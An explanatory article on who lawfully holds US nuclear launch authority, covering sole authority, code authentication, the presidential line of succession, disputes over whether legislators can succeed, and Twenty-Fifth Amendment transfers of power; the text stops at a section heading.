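# Who Holds Nuclear Launch Authority When US Presidential Leadership Is Unclear or Disputed

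## How a US nuclear order is given and what has to be checked

In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the president needs no one's consent to do so. Officials call this policy sole authority. It depends on knowing who the president is, which is usually too obvious to need checking. But presidents have died in office, been shot and gone under anaesthetic, and the officials around them have at times doubted that they were fit to serve. In such cases, someone has to work out who can lawfully give the order, and the officers who would carry it out have to learn the answer, possibly within minutes.

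When a caller on a secure line to the Pentagon orders a nuclear strike, the officer who answers must check that the order is valid. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command (the military command responsible for the nuclear forces), says troops must follow orders "provided they are legal and have come from competent authority." The Congressional Research Service quotes him in its briefing for Congress on launch authority. Most of the public argument is about legality, meaning whether a given strike would break the laws of war. Competent authority gets far less attention because it is not normally in doubt.

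### Where sole authority comes from

*All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 report by Knight-Boyle for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the orders behind the atomic bombing of Japan. The directive for Hiroshima, issued in July 1945 with the approval of the secretary of war and the army chief of staff, also ordered the air force to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, the general who ran the bomb project reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. George Marshall, the army chief of staff, wrote back by hand that no one was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President." President Harry Truman told his cabinet the same day that the atomic bombing would stop.

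The policy began as a restraint and became a general rule three years later. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the president decide when the military would receive atomic weapons, but did not require his approval each time someone used one. In July 1948 Truman told his defense secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to use one. That September the National Security Council adopted the conclusions of a paper, NSC-30, under which the Chief Executive decides on the use of atomic weapons "when he considers such decision to be required." Later administrations kept the rule, and the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) restates that the president "remains the sole authority to direct U.S. nuclear employment."

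The Congressional Research Service treats sole authority as inherent in the president's constitutional role as Commander in Chief, while Knight-Boyle calls it largely a policy tradition, with the Commander in Chief clause as its usual legal support. This disagreement matters a lot to anyone who wants Congress to limit the power, but little to the officer who receives the order. On either view, the power belongs to an office, which NSC-30 identifies as that of the Chief Executive. The lawful holder is therefore whoever has the president's powers at a given moment under the Constitution and statute.

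The main argument for the policy has changed since Truman. Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that it still keeps the weapons out of the hands of rogue commanders. But according to Knight-Boyle, the main argument now is that one person can answer an attack faster than a committee can. Responding faster also leaves less time to check who is calling.

### Warning, advice, decision

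Peter Feaver, a political scientist who once served on the National Security Council staff, distinguishes cases in which the military wakes the president, because missiles seem to be on the way, from cases in which the president wakes the military. In the second situation, the president might first consult his defense secretary and generals, or he might call the command center without warning. *Presidents Do Have Limits on Nuclear Use — but Need More*, by Gronlund and Wright, treats the call without warning as a separate case because nobody at the command center would be expecting it.

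The system's designers mostly had an incoming attack in mind. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes, minute by minute, how such an attack would unfold. Bruce Blair was a Princeton researcher who co-founded Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons.

| Minutes after a Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | US infrared satellites detect the missile's hot exhaust |
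| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that an attack is under way |
| 4–9 | The president gets the news, and whichever advisers are within reach join a call |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president names an option and proves his identity |
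| 18–20 | The Pentagon sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Launch crews check the order and prepare the missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |

An incoming missile's flight time limits how long every step can take. A missile from Russian territory needs about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the US coast might need half that. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service think the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide after the other steps. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, wrote that in some high-threat situations the briefing may shrink to 30 seconds, with six minutes or less to deliberate. The Nuclear Threat Initiative puts the president's decision time at two or three minutes at best. These estimates depend on how long it takes to confirm the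 attack and how late the US can safely launch its missiles.

In the table, the president proves his identity in minute 17. A submarine-launched missile with a 15-minute flight could have hit Washington by then, and the person giving the order might be a successor whom the duty officer has never spoken to. Time is therefore shortest when the officer is most likely to be dealing with an unexpected caller.

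Ten minutes is a worst case, though. The Department of Defense states that the United States "does not depend on a launch-under-attack policy," meaning that it can retaliate credibly without firing before the enemy's warheads arrive. Dumbacher likewise notes that a president may ride out an attack and respond with the forces that survive. If the president starts the conversation himself when no attack is under way, there is time for questions. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that officers would ask them and bring in senior advisers, but Blair was much less sure that officers would hold out against a president who insisted.

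The hub for the call is the National Military Command Center, a command post inside the Pentagon. According to Gronlund and Wright, five teams of some two dozen people each take turns staffing it around the clock. When a warning looks serious, the center or Strategic Command sets up an emergency conference with the president and whichever advisers can be reached. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the center turns this into a decision conference, the formal call in which the president hears advice, gives the order and proves his identity. General Mark Milley was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, in January 2021. In *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*, a memorandum he later gave Congress, he wrote that the procedures require a decision conference "for authentication and to verify presidential orders,"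 and listed the secretary of defense, the chairman and legal counsel among its main participants.

The advisers on the call have no say in the decision. Blair reported that in exercises and real alerts key advisers often failed to join in time, and that sometimes none of them did, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) described an even shorter process in which the president calls the duty officer, reads out a code and names an attack option, and "no other official need be involved." This is consistent with Milley's account, because he was describing what the staff must set up, while the Union of Concerned Scientists was describing what could stop the order. The emergency procedures, which are classified, presumably specify exactly what the duty officer should do if nobody else joins.

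The conference may still be the best existing check on who holds the office, though nobody designed it for that. A defense secretary or a White House lawyer on the line would probably know if the president had gone into surgery an hour ago, while the duty officer might not.

### The satchel, the code card and the message

A military aide stays near the president at all times with a satchel of about 40 pounds, nicknamed the "football." It holds a book of strike options. Planners cut the book down to something like a menu after President Jimmy Carter complained that the original was too dense to use in a hurry. The president can also ask for an option not in the book. Strategic Command can put together a small strike fairly quickly, but a large one with new objectives would take longer than a crisis allows.

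Accounts differ on whether the satchel contains a means of communication. Knight-Boyle describes secure equipment inside it for reaching the command center, and the Congressional Research Service says the president gives his authorization through the satchel. Blair wrote that it holds war plans but no communications gear. In practice, the aide carrying it can get the president connected. The satchel lets a president choose a strike and reach the people who can order it, but it has no launch button.

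The president confirms their identity to those people with a code card, or "biscuit," reportedly a plastic card about the size of an index card. A machine at the National Security Agency generates a new random code for it every day. Some presidents carry the card in a pocket and others leave it in the satchel. The card cannot launch weapons, so the common phrase "the nuclear codes" is misleading. The codes that unlock the weapons are kept in the military command centers, and the president never has them.

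When the president names an option, the command center challenges him, he reads from the card, and an officer compares the answer with the center's own copy. This check, called authentication, takes seconds and confirms that an order comes from the person or post named as its source. The officer who makes it need not be very senior. Blair noted that a one-star general or admiral heads the cell, but the ranking officer on duty is normally a colonel.

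If the codes match, the center turns the decision into an Emergency Action Message, the coded order that goes out to the forces. The message, reportedly only about 150 characters long, contains the strike plan, the launch time, the codes that unlock the weapons and separate codes that let crews recognise the message as genuine. If the Pentagon is out of action, Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska or an airborne command post can send the message. Whoever takes over would also have to decide whether the caller is the right person, with fewer ways to find out.

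The crews open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. On a submarine, launch reportedly takes four people, and the missiles are ready about 15 minutes after the order. Blair added that if a submarine received the order with no earlier rise in alert level, it would surface to confirm it. Bombers need hours. Land-based missiles are the fastest, and their crews launch them by vote. A squadron has 50 missiles and five launch crews of two officers each. To vote for launch, both officers in a crew turn their keys at the set time. Two votes out of five launch the missiles, even if the other three crews refuse or are dead, and nobody can recall them afterwards.

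The command centers hold every code in the message, so matching codes show a crew only that the order came from a command center. The crews then assume, as Blair put it, that the order began with the president. They cannot test that assumption from underground, and Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that the military presumes orders arriving through the chain of command to be legal and from competent authority. Any check on the person giving the order therefore has to happen before the message goes out.

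### Who commands and who passes the message on

Many people take part in a launch without having authority over it. Under the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, the military chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the combatant commanders, who lead the forces in the field, unless the president directs otherwise. That chain does not include the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Milley explained his January 2021 conduct by distinguishing the chain of command from the chain of communication, the route by which advice and orders travel, and said he was part of the latter. *Clarifying the Issue of Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (Trachtenberg, 2021) cites a Defense Department directive that makes the chairman an adviser and concludes that a launch does not need his approval.

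The president can order the use of nuclear weapons without the defense secretary's approval, even though the secretary is in the chain of command. Blair was emphatic that the secretary does not confirm a nuclear order "or otherwise bless it in any way." He suspected that the Defense Department's old term "National Command Authority" had helped spread the opposite belief. The term referred to the president and the secretary of defense, or their deputized alternates or successors, which makes it sound as if both must agree.

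Milley's memorandum nearly repeats the end of that definition, using "duly deputized alternates or successors" for the people whose communications the chairman passes on to the commanders. Officers are thus already supposed to take orders from a successor, but they first have to know that there is one and who it is.

### A correct code from the wrong person

Three things have to be established about a caller: who lawfully holds launch authority, who has the codes, and who is speaking. On an ordinary day these are all the same person, so treating them as one question is fine as shorthand. Gronlund and Wright do this when they write of the code "proving they are the president," and Knight-Boyle does the same in describing the code as confirming that the caller is the president and therefore has the authority.

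Suppose a president about to have an operation temporarily transfers his powers to the vice president under Section 3 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment. As acting president, she exercises the powers of the office without becoming president. He wakes up sooner than expected, sees alarming news and calls the Pentagon to give a nuclear order. He reads the correct code from his own card, and the duty officer recognizes his voice. These checks correctly confirm his identity, but he has no right to give the order because he has not yet sent Congress the written declaration that takes his powers back.

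The match shows the officer that the caller has the codes. Together with the voice, it is decent evidence of who is speaking. It is evidence that the caller lawfully holds launch authority only to the extent that somebody made sure the card went to the right person, and in the hospital room nobody did. The caller there lacks entitlement, the legal right to give the order, and authentication cannot supply it.

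The code can fail even to identify who is speaking. Presidents have reportedly mislaid their cards, and Blair worried that intruders might generate fake presidential commands with matching codes. Better technology, such as a stronger code, a second factor or a better voice check, could make impersonation much harder, but it would not have stopped the man in the hospital bed, who was not an impostor.

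### Always and never

A check on entitlement cannot simply be added, because the system has two conflicting aims. The weapons must always work when the lawful holder of launch authority orders their use, since they would otherwise deter nobody, and they must never work without such an order. Milley's memorandum states both aims in one sentence, as does most official writing on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the network of systems that warn the president, link him to his advisers and carry his orders.

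Most of the safeguards for the "never" half, preventing unauthorised use, are at the bottom of the chain. No single person other than the president can have access to or control of the weapons. Locks that need codes from a command center were added to the bombers in 1970, the land-based missiles in 1977 and the submarine missiles only in 1997. These measures make it very hard for a rogue crew to use the weapons. At the top, most of the design favours "always", ensuring that an order is carried out, because one person decides, no one has a veto, and two crews out of five are enough to launch. During the Cold War, presidents moved further towards "always" through predelegation, which gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances.

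Any new check at the top creates another way for an order from the lawful holder of launch authority to fail. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed in 2017 that, for any order for nuclear first use, the defense secretary should confirm that it came from the president and the attorney general should certify that it is legal. Blair thought this one of the strongest proposals of its kind. The attorney general would also be a natural person to ask whether the caller holds the office. But somebody has to find the attorney general, who may be asleep, on a plane or dead, and who may have taken a side if the presidency is in dispute. The delay seems acceptable for a first strike that isn't urgent, but if missiles are already in the air, it could prevent the lawful holder from responding before they land.

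For now people make these judgments, and official policy is to keep it that way. The Department of Defense promises a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that Congress, in its defense act for fiscal year 2025, made it policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise "the validation of communication from command authorities." This protects the existing checks from AI errors, but it doesn't help a colonel who has a matching code, hears a familiar voice and has also heard a rumour that the president handed over power that morning. If he waits to find out, he may delay a lawful order, and an enemy who knew he would wait could time an attack for such a moment.

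## Finding the lawful successor when the presidency is vacant

Under Section 1 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, if a president dies, resigns or is removed from office, "the Vice President shall become President." The new president has sole launch authority from that moment. When a president dies, this transfer happens without anyone signing anything.

*Presidential Succession* (Neale, 2020), a report for Congress, explains that the original Constitution left it unclear whether a vice president in this position became president or only stood in for one. When William Henry Harrison died in 1841, a month after his inauguration, Vice President John Tyler took the presidential oath and claimed the office itself. Congress accepted this, and the amendment made it law in 1967. The rule came up again in July 2026, during the conflict with Iran. *JD Vance would have final say on US response to Iran*,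 an Associated Press article in Gulf News, explained that if an assassin killed President Donald Trump, Vice President JD Vance would decide how to retaliate, and no automatic "dead man's switch" would do it for him.

Section 1 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment depends on somebody knowing that the president is dead. If the president is missing in a collapsed building, the vice president does not become president, and power would have to pass under the separate rules for a president who is unable to serve.

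### The order after the vice president

If no vice president is able to serve either, the Presidential Succession Act of 1947 applies. Justia's *Vacancy in offices of both President and Vice President* (2024) reproduces its current text, which puts the Speaker of the House of Representatives first, then the president pro tempore of the Senate, a largely ceremonial post that by custom goes to the majority party's longest-serving senator. Fifteen cabinet officers follow, from the secretary of state to the secretary of homeland security, in roughly the order in which Congress created their departments. Alexander Haig, then secretary of state, left out the two legislators when he described the order to reporters after the 1981 shooting of Ronald Reagan.

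Whoever takes over this way is an acting president, with the same power to order a launch as an elected one. An acting president normally serves until the end of the four-year term, but if the vacancy arose because the president or vice president was unable to serve, the acting president serves only until one of them recovers. A successor must meet the Constitution's requirements for the presidency, so a secretary of state who is not a natural-born citizen is skipped.

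Nobody has ever acted as president under this law or its two predecessors, so no court has had to interpret its unclear passages. But the country has come close. Before 1967 there was no way to fill a vacant vice presidency, and Neale notes that the post stayed empty for almost 14 months after John F. Kennedy's assassination. The next two people in line were a Speaker aged 71 and a president pro tempore aged 86. In 1881, during the 79 days between James Garfield's shooting and his death, there was neither a Speaker nor a president pro tempore, and the law then in force named nobody else.

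### Whether members of Congress can succeed

The Constitution lets Congress declare "what Officer shall then act as President" when the presidency and vice presidency are both vacant. If the Speaker of the House is not an "Officer" within the meaning of that clause, Congress had no power to include the Speaker in the line of succession, and the secretary of state follows the vice president.

*Is the Presidential Succession Law Constitutional?* (Amar and Amar, 1995) concludes that members of Congress cannot lawfully be in the line of succession. The Constitution bars anyone who holds an "Office under the United States" from sitting in Congress, so a sitting member cannot be that kind of officer. An early draft of the succession clause required the successor to be an "officer of the United States," but a drafting committee later cut the last four words, apparently for style. James Madison,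 who had attended the whole convention, thought Congress made a mistake when it put its own leaders into the first succession law in 1792.

The Amars admit this is "not quite a slam dunk." Article I says the House shall choose "their Speaker and other Officers," which makes the Speaker an officer of some kind. They reply that if the succession clause covers everyone the Constitution calls an officer, it also covers state officials, and Congress could make the governor of Virginia next in line. That would be an odd result for a convention trying to strengthen the national government.

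The Amars' structural arguments concern the incentives that the succession law gives legislators. The House impeaches presidents and the Senate tries them, so a legislator in the line of succession helps to judge a case that could make him president. In 1868 Benjamin Wade, the president pro tempore, voted to convict President Andrew Johnson. There was no vice president, so conviction would have made Wade president, and he had apparently already picked his cabinet. The Senate fell one vote short of convicting Johnson. In 1974 a Democratic Congress took 121 days to confirm Nelson Rockefeller, a Republican, as vice president, and the Democratic Speaker was next in line throughout. The Amars concede that Congress had real questions to ask about Rockefeller's finances, but they argue that the law also gave it a reason to delay.

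History also gives the critics some support. Neale reports that other members of Congress who had attended the convention disagreed with Madison in 1792. He also cites Howard Wasserman, a law professor, who told the Senate in 2003 that the missing words might be deliberate. Elsewhere the Constitution says "Officers of the United States" when it means the executive branch, so "Officer" alone could well mean something broader. An essay in the Heritage Foundation's guide to the Constitution takes the word to cover appointed posts in all three branches plus the presiding officers of Congress. That reading includes the Speaker but not the governor of Virginia, which answers the Amars' best textual reply. Blackman (2020) argues similarly in *The Atlantic* that the law has no problem if the Speaker is an officer. A legal scholar who contributes to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, writes that he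 once agreed with the brothers but no longer does. Akhil Amar was unmoved when he testified to a House committee. In *Presidential Succession Act*, Amar (2004) called the law "a disastrous statute, an accident waiting to happen."

The two sides' textual arguments are about equally strong. The conflict-of-interest argument is stronger, but it is mainly a reason for Congress to change the law. It doesn't give a Pentagon duty officer a good reason to ignore a statute that has been in force since 1947 and that no court has struck down. The officer would presumably follow it and treat the Speaker as next in line.

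However, a secretary of state would have a respectable argument for doing otherwise. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy warns that the two could both claim the presidency "with some legitimacy," creating a far worse dispute than the one over the 2000 election. The Amars make almost the same point in support of their own side, arguing that because a successor takes over in a crisis, even a little doubt about his title is too much. That doubt will last as long as serious people disagree, so neither side can remove it by argument. Congress could remove it by taking legislators out of the line of succession. A court could also rule on the question, but would probably wait until somebody was already claiming the office.

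### Resigning first and swearing in

The Speaker must resign from Congress before becoming acting president. The statute says that he shall act "upon his resignation as Speaker and as Representative in Congress," because the Constitution does not let a sitting member hold executive office. Until he resigns, he has no authority to order a launch. The same applies to the president pro tempore, who must give up his Senate seat.

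The statute does not specify who should receive the resignation or what form it should take. A Speaker in a bunker could presumably write one quickly, but an officer on the phone would have to take the Speaker's word for it or ask to see it. The statute also does not assign any official to certify that a successor has met the conditions.

The order of events is different for cabinet officers. The statute says that the highest eligible officer on the list "shall act as President," and that taking the oath counts as resigning from the cabinet. It doesn't make the oath a condition for acting, but the Constitution requires a president to swear it before he starts to execute the office, and a careful lawyer would want an acting president to do the same. An order that a secretary of state gives in the minutes before someone finds a judge and a text of the oath could therefore be disputed, even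 though it may be the only one that can arrive in time if missiles are on the way.

These resignations are permanent, which discourages officials from serving as acting president for a short time. The Amars imagine a president who needs an operation and two weeks' recovery while the vice presidency is empty. Neither legislator is likely to give up a seat in Congress to serve for two weeks. The secretary of state could step in, but would need a new nomination and Senate vote to return to the job. All three have good reasons to wait and hope that nothing happens while the only person with launch authority is unconscious.

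Madison's deeper objection was that Congress could attach the president's powers only to an office, so a successor had to keep the old post to keep the new one. The Amars use this argument against the Speaker, who is no longer an officer of any kind after resigning. But the 1947 law also makes cabinet officers resign. If Madison was right, a secretary of state who takes the oath loses the post that entitled him to act, and nobody in the line of succession could continue to serve after being sworn in. A court would surely avoid that result, most likely by striking out the resignation rule for the cabinet.

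### Acting secretaries

Acting secretaries often fill cabinet posts until the Senate confirms someone. The statute limits the cabinet part of the line of succession to "officers appointed, by and with the advice and consent of the Senate," so an acting secretary whom the Senate has never confirmed to any office is excluded.

An acting department head whom the Senate confirmed to a different job is a harder case. Todd Blanche, whom the Senate had confirmed as deputy attorney general, was acting attorney general in April 2026. The statute does not explicitly require Senate confirmation to the listed post, so Blanche arguably qualifies. But the list names the "Attorney General," and someone filling in for the attorney general may not be one. The Washington Times (2026) included him in the line of succession without comment.

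Doubt about Blanche's eligibility could affect a launch only after an attack that killed almost everyone ahead of him, but such an attack is the main reason for having a long list. The next officer down, the secretary of the interior, would then also have a claim. The dispute would be hard to resolve quickly, because the statute does not let a higher cabinet officer displace a lower one who has already started to act. Blanche would lose his turn if he was eligible but the interior secretary started acting first, and any orders he gave would be void from the start if he was ineligible.

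### Displacing an acting president

A cabinet officer who is acting as president can lose the job to a legislator. Under the statute, he serves until the end of the term, "but not after a qualified and prior-entitled individual is able to act." Critics call this bumping. In Neale's example, a cabinet officer takes over because there is no Speaker, the House then elects one, and the new Speaker resigns from Congress and replaces the cabinet officer.

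The rule that lets a person in a higher office displace an acting president is in the subsection on cabinet officers, and it does not let one cabinet officer displace another. A president pro tempore who takes over comes under a different subsection, which keeps him in office for the rest of the term unless an elected president or vice president recovers or finally qualifies. A Speaker who becomes available late can therefore displace the secretary of state but apparently not the president pro tempore. Neale's summary is broader than the text because it applies the displacement rule to anyone acting under the law.

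The wording leaves some doubt about whether a Speaker who was reachable but declined can later change his mind. He was always "able to act," so one could argue that he gave up his claim by declining. The Amars think that the law lets him change his mind, and so do Ornstein and Marshall, in *Our Perilous Succession Process*. Norman Ornstein is a political scientist who helped to create a commission on the subject after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Thurgood Marshall Jr. dealt with continuity of government as secretary to Bill Clinton's cabinet. They explain that Congress added the rule in 1947 because a Speaker might be far from Washington when the country needed a president at once. The rule let someone nearer take over without the Speaker losing his place.

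The Amars think that displacement is unconstitutional even if the Speaker is an officer. Under the succession clause, an acting president serves "until the Disability be removed, or a President shall be elected," and the clause does not provide for replacement by another successor. Neither earlier succession law allowed it, and Senator George Hoar, who wrote the 1886 law, said that the Constitution forbade it. Ornstein and Marshall raise a practical objection that is at least as serious, which is that a Speaker could threaten to take the job unless the acting president did what he wanted. In a nuclear crisis, a Speaker who disliked the acting president's plans could end that person's launch authority by signing a letter of resignation from the House. He would not need a vote, a hearing or anyone's agreement, and the military might not learn of the change until afterwards.

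### Three hours without a Speaker

Suppose an attack on Washington at 2 p.m. kills the president, the vice president and the president pro tempore, who would otherwise come ahead of the secretary of state. Nobody can reach the Speaker, so the secretary of state takes the oath at 3 p.m. The Speaker appears at 5 p.m., unhurt, and at 5:20 he resigns from the House and is sworn in.

Who can order a launch depends on whether the Amars are right that the Constitution bars legislators from the line of succession, and on whether a Speaker who cannot be found has failed to qualify. The statute passes over the Speaker only if "there is no Speaker, or the Speaker fails to qualify."

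| Time | The absent Speaker has failed to qualify | The absent Speaker has not failed to qualify | The Amars are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00–3:00 | Secretary of state, though some would say only after the oath | Nobody | Secretary of state, with the same doubt about the oath |
| 3:00–5:00 | Secretary of state | Nobody | Secretary of state |
| 5:00–5:20 | Secretary of state | Nobody | Secretary of state |
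| After 5:20 | Speaker | Speaker | Secretary of state |

The middle reading is hard to believe because it would leave a country under attack with no lawful commander for more than three hours because one man's phone was off. It also fits badly with Ornstein and Marshall's account of why the displacement rule exists. Congress would hardly have let a Speaker who arrived late replace a cabinet officer if the Speaker's absence had prevented the cabinet officer from taking over in the first place. The secretary of state is therefore very probably the lawful holder from 3 p.m. to 5 p.m.

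The twenty minutes after 5 p.m. are a little less certain, but the better reading is that the secretary keeps the authority until the Speaker resigns. The statute uses the word "qualified," and a Speaker who is still a member of the House is not qualified. One could instead read "able to act" to mean that the secretary's authority ends as soon as the Speaker arrives, which would create a new gap until he resigns.

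The dangerous period starts at 5:20, when two people could claim to be acting president. Under the statute, the former Speaker now holds that role, and the former secretary is a private citizen who has lost the cabinet post. On the Amars' view, the secretary is still acting president and the former Speaker is a private citizen. Both have taken the oath, and the officers who must now choose between them may have spent two hours taking orders from the secretary. They would probably follow the statute.

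The Speaker could avoid all this by staying in the House, which the law allows but doesn't encourage. If he doesn't resign, the secretary's claim is valid under both the sensible reading of the statute and the Amars' view.

### When nobody has qualified by noon on January 20

Under the Twentieth Amendment, a president's term ends at noon on January 20 whether or not there is a successor, so an outgoing president cannot stay on even briefly to cover a delay. If the president-elect has died by then, the vice president-elect becomes president. If the president-elect is alive but has not qualified, for instance because the election is still unsettled, the vice president-elect acts as president until a president qualifies.

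If neither the president-elect nor the vice president-elect has qualified, the Presidential Succession Act of 1947 applies, and the Speaker is next in line. The Speaker would have to resign from Congress to serve, and would lose the presidential authority as soon as a president or vice president qualified, possibly the next morning. A Speaker might well refuse those terms. The president pro tempore would face the same choice, and the cabinet may not provide a successor because outgoing secretaries usually leave with their president.

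The Amars' objection is much weaker here. For a mid-term double vacancy, the Constitution lets Congress name an "Officer." For a failure to qualify, the Twentieth Amendment lets Congress declare "who shall then act as President," wording that clearly covers a Speaker. LegBranch's *Congress, Fix the Succession Act* proposes keeping legislators in the line of succession only for a disputed election that runs past inauguration day, when there is no cabinet to turn to.

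The law works well enough if everyone agrees that nobody has qualified, but badly if two candidates both claim to have won and take the oath at noon. Each would say that he had qualified and that the Speaker had no role, while the Speaker could say that neither had qualified and claim to be acting president. The statute names nobody to decide between them. The military would have up to three people claiming the right to give nuclear orders, and would have to decide who got the new codes at noon.

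### Who is in the line now

On 25 April 2026 a gunman tried to kill senior officials at the White House Correspondents' Association dinner, a gathering of journalists and politicians in a Washington hotel. Trump was there and so, according to The Washington Times, were six of the first seven people in line to succeed him. In statutory order, they were Vance, Speaker Mike Johnson, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Blanche.

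The seventh was Charles Grassley, the president pro tempore, who was 92 and at home recovering from surgery. For events such as the State of the Union address, the White House keeps one official in the line away from the building as a "designated survivor." Trump picked Doug Collins, the secretary of veterans affairs, in both 2025 and 2026, Sullivan reported for Reuters. The White House named no single survivor for the dinner, according to the Washington Examiner's *WHCA shooting exposes concerns over line of succession, Cabinet presence*. Ornstein and Marshall wrote that Grassley was the only person in the line who was not there. That may be an overstatement, since Sullivan reported that "many" cabinet officials attended, not all. But if the president, the vice president and the Speaker had died, launch authority would have passed to Grassley as soon as he resigned from the Senate, if he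 was well enough to act.

The November 2026 elections will change the top of the list. Democrats won the House, and WGCU's *Democrats formally nominate Hakeem Jeffries for speaker of the House* (2026) put them at 257 seats or more, with some races undecided. The new House votes for a Speaker on 3 January 2027, and Jeffries is widely expected to win. Democrats will also control the Senate, with 56 seats according to the Senate Democratic Caucus's *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026). That announcement does not name a president pro tempore, but by custom the post would go to Patty Murray of Washington, who held it from 2023 to 2025.

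From January, the two people behind Vance in the line of succession will probably both be Democrats. If Trump and Vance died, the presidency and its launch authority would change parties without an election. Congress knew about this possibility in 1947, but the possibility has become more common than Congress probably expected. Neale counts divided government in 42 of the law's first 73 years.

There will also be a short gap on 3 January, because the old House ends at noon and there will be no Speaker until the new House elects one. The Senate does not dissolve in the same way, so Grassley should stay next in line after Vance until the Senate replaces him. If he had to take over during that gap, the text suggests that Jeffries could not displace him later.

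### Proposals to change the order

Most reformers want to remove legislators from the line of succession. Two Washington think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, founded the private Continuity of Government Commission in 2002 to plan for a catastrophic attack on the capital. According to Ornstein and Marshall, its 2009 report, *The Continuity of the Presidency*, proposed dropping the congressional leaders and adding new successors who live outside Washington, whom the president would nominate and the Senate would confirm. A renewed commission later made a simpler proposal, whose core recommendation, according to the summary on Election Law Blog, is a line made up only of the president's cabinet.

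A cabinet-only line would end the argument over "Officer," and a Speaker could no longer displace an acting president. In the example above, the secretary of state would be the lawful holder from 2 p.m. onwards under every reading. A cabinet-only line would not help if everyone in it were in the same hotel ballroom, but the first commission's extra successors would solve that problem. It would also leave the January 20 gap open unless Congress wrote a separate rule for it, as LegBranch suggests. The Fordham Law School Rule of Law Clinic (2022) likewise proposed separate reforms for vacancies before and after inauguration. The Amars would also require an early presidential election after a double vacancy, as the 1792 law did. Truman wanted this too, but Congress left it out of the 1947 law.

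None of this needs a constitutional amendment. A member of the renewed commission wrote in Washington Monthly that an ordinary act of Congress would be enough. But the only change Congress made in the years after the 2001 attacks was to add the secretary of homeland security to the end of the line of succession in 2006. Within two weeks of the 2026 dinner, Ornstein and Marshall wrote that nothing had come of either commission's report and called the present Congress's willingness to act "nil."

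They therefore propose that if Congress will not remove its leaders from the line of succession, it should at least put the House leader of the president's own party next after the vice president, followed by that party's Senate leader. From January 2027 those would be Jim Jordan and John Thune, so the presidency would stay with the Republicans. But this change would increase the legal doubt. The Constitution makes the Speaker an officer in at least one sense, and even the Heritage Foundation essay extends the word only to the presiding officers of Congress. A minority leader like Jordan is not a presiding officer, so a secretary of state who contested his order to launch would have a better case than against a Speaker.

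## Deciding who has power when a president's fitness is disputed

When a president is alive but may be unable to do the job, someone has to decide whether he is unable. Until 1967, the Constitution did not specify who. Vice presidents did not want to look like usurpers, so none took over from a disabled president, even when a stroke left Woodrow Wilson an invalid for the last eighteen months of his term. Kalt and Pozen write in *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment* that this reluctance looked increasingly irresponsible once there were nuclear weapons, because the country needed a working president at all times.

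Sections 3 and 4 of the amendment name the people who decide. Under either section, the president keeps the office while the vice president, as acting president, holds its powers, including launch authority.

### When the president hands over power

In a Section 3 transfer, the president signs a declaration that he is "unable to discharge the powers and duties of his office" and sends it to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate. The vice president then acts as president until the president sends them a second declaration reversing the first. *Presidential Disability Under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment* (Neale, 2018) explains that the first declaration can name the hour when power transfers, and that the president can take it back without anyone's agreement. The drafters made the return easy so that presidents would be less reluctant to hand over power.

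The 25th Amendment does not require anyone to tell the Pentagon that presidential power has been transferred. The written declaration goes to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, who have no part in a nuclear launch. The officers who do have a part must learn of the transfer some other way.

Presidents have made four of these transfers, all for planned medical procedures.

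| Date | President | Acting president | Procedure | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July 1985 | Ronald Reagan | George H. W. Bush | Removal of a growth from the colon | 7 hours 54 minutes |
| 29 June 2002 | George W. Bush | Dick Cheney | Colonoscopy | About 2¼ hours |
| 21 July 2007 | George W. Bush | Dick Cheney | Colonoscopy | About 2¼ hours |
| 19 November 2021 | Joe Biden | Kamala Harris | Colonoscopy | A few hours at most |

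The clock times for the first three come from Neale, who dates the 2002 transfer to 28 June, although the White House filed the letters under 29 June.

Reagan's letter handed his powers to Bush but added that he did not think the drafters had meant Section 3 for such short absences. His counsel later said that Reagan was worried about setting a precedent for his successors. Senator Birch Bayh, the amendment's main author, thought Reagan had used Section 3 anyway because "there was no other way it could have been done." Bayh must be right, because otherwise Bush had no authority, and for nearly eight hours the only lawful holder was a man in surgery or recovering from it. Still, an officer who read the letter that morning would have seen Reagan hand over his powers while doubting that the only provision allowing him to do so was meant for his situation.

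Some presidents may have gone under anaesthetic without transferring power to the vice president. John Feerick, a law professor who helped write the amendment, covers such cases in the Heritage Foundation's *The Presidential Succession Amendment*. Donald Trump's former press secretary strongly implies in her book that he had a colonoscopy in 2019 without telling the public or using Section 3. If he was unconscious, he still lawfully held launch authority but could not have given an order, and Vice President Mike Pence had no legal authority to give one in his place.

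A president could sign a letter in advance that would transfer power if he were suddenly incapacitated, for example by a coma. Feerick asks who would decide that the letter's condition had been met, and what to do if the president disagreed.

### When others declare the president unable

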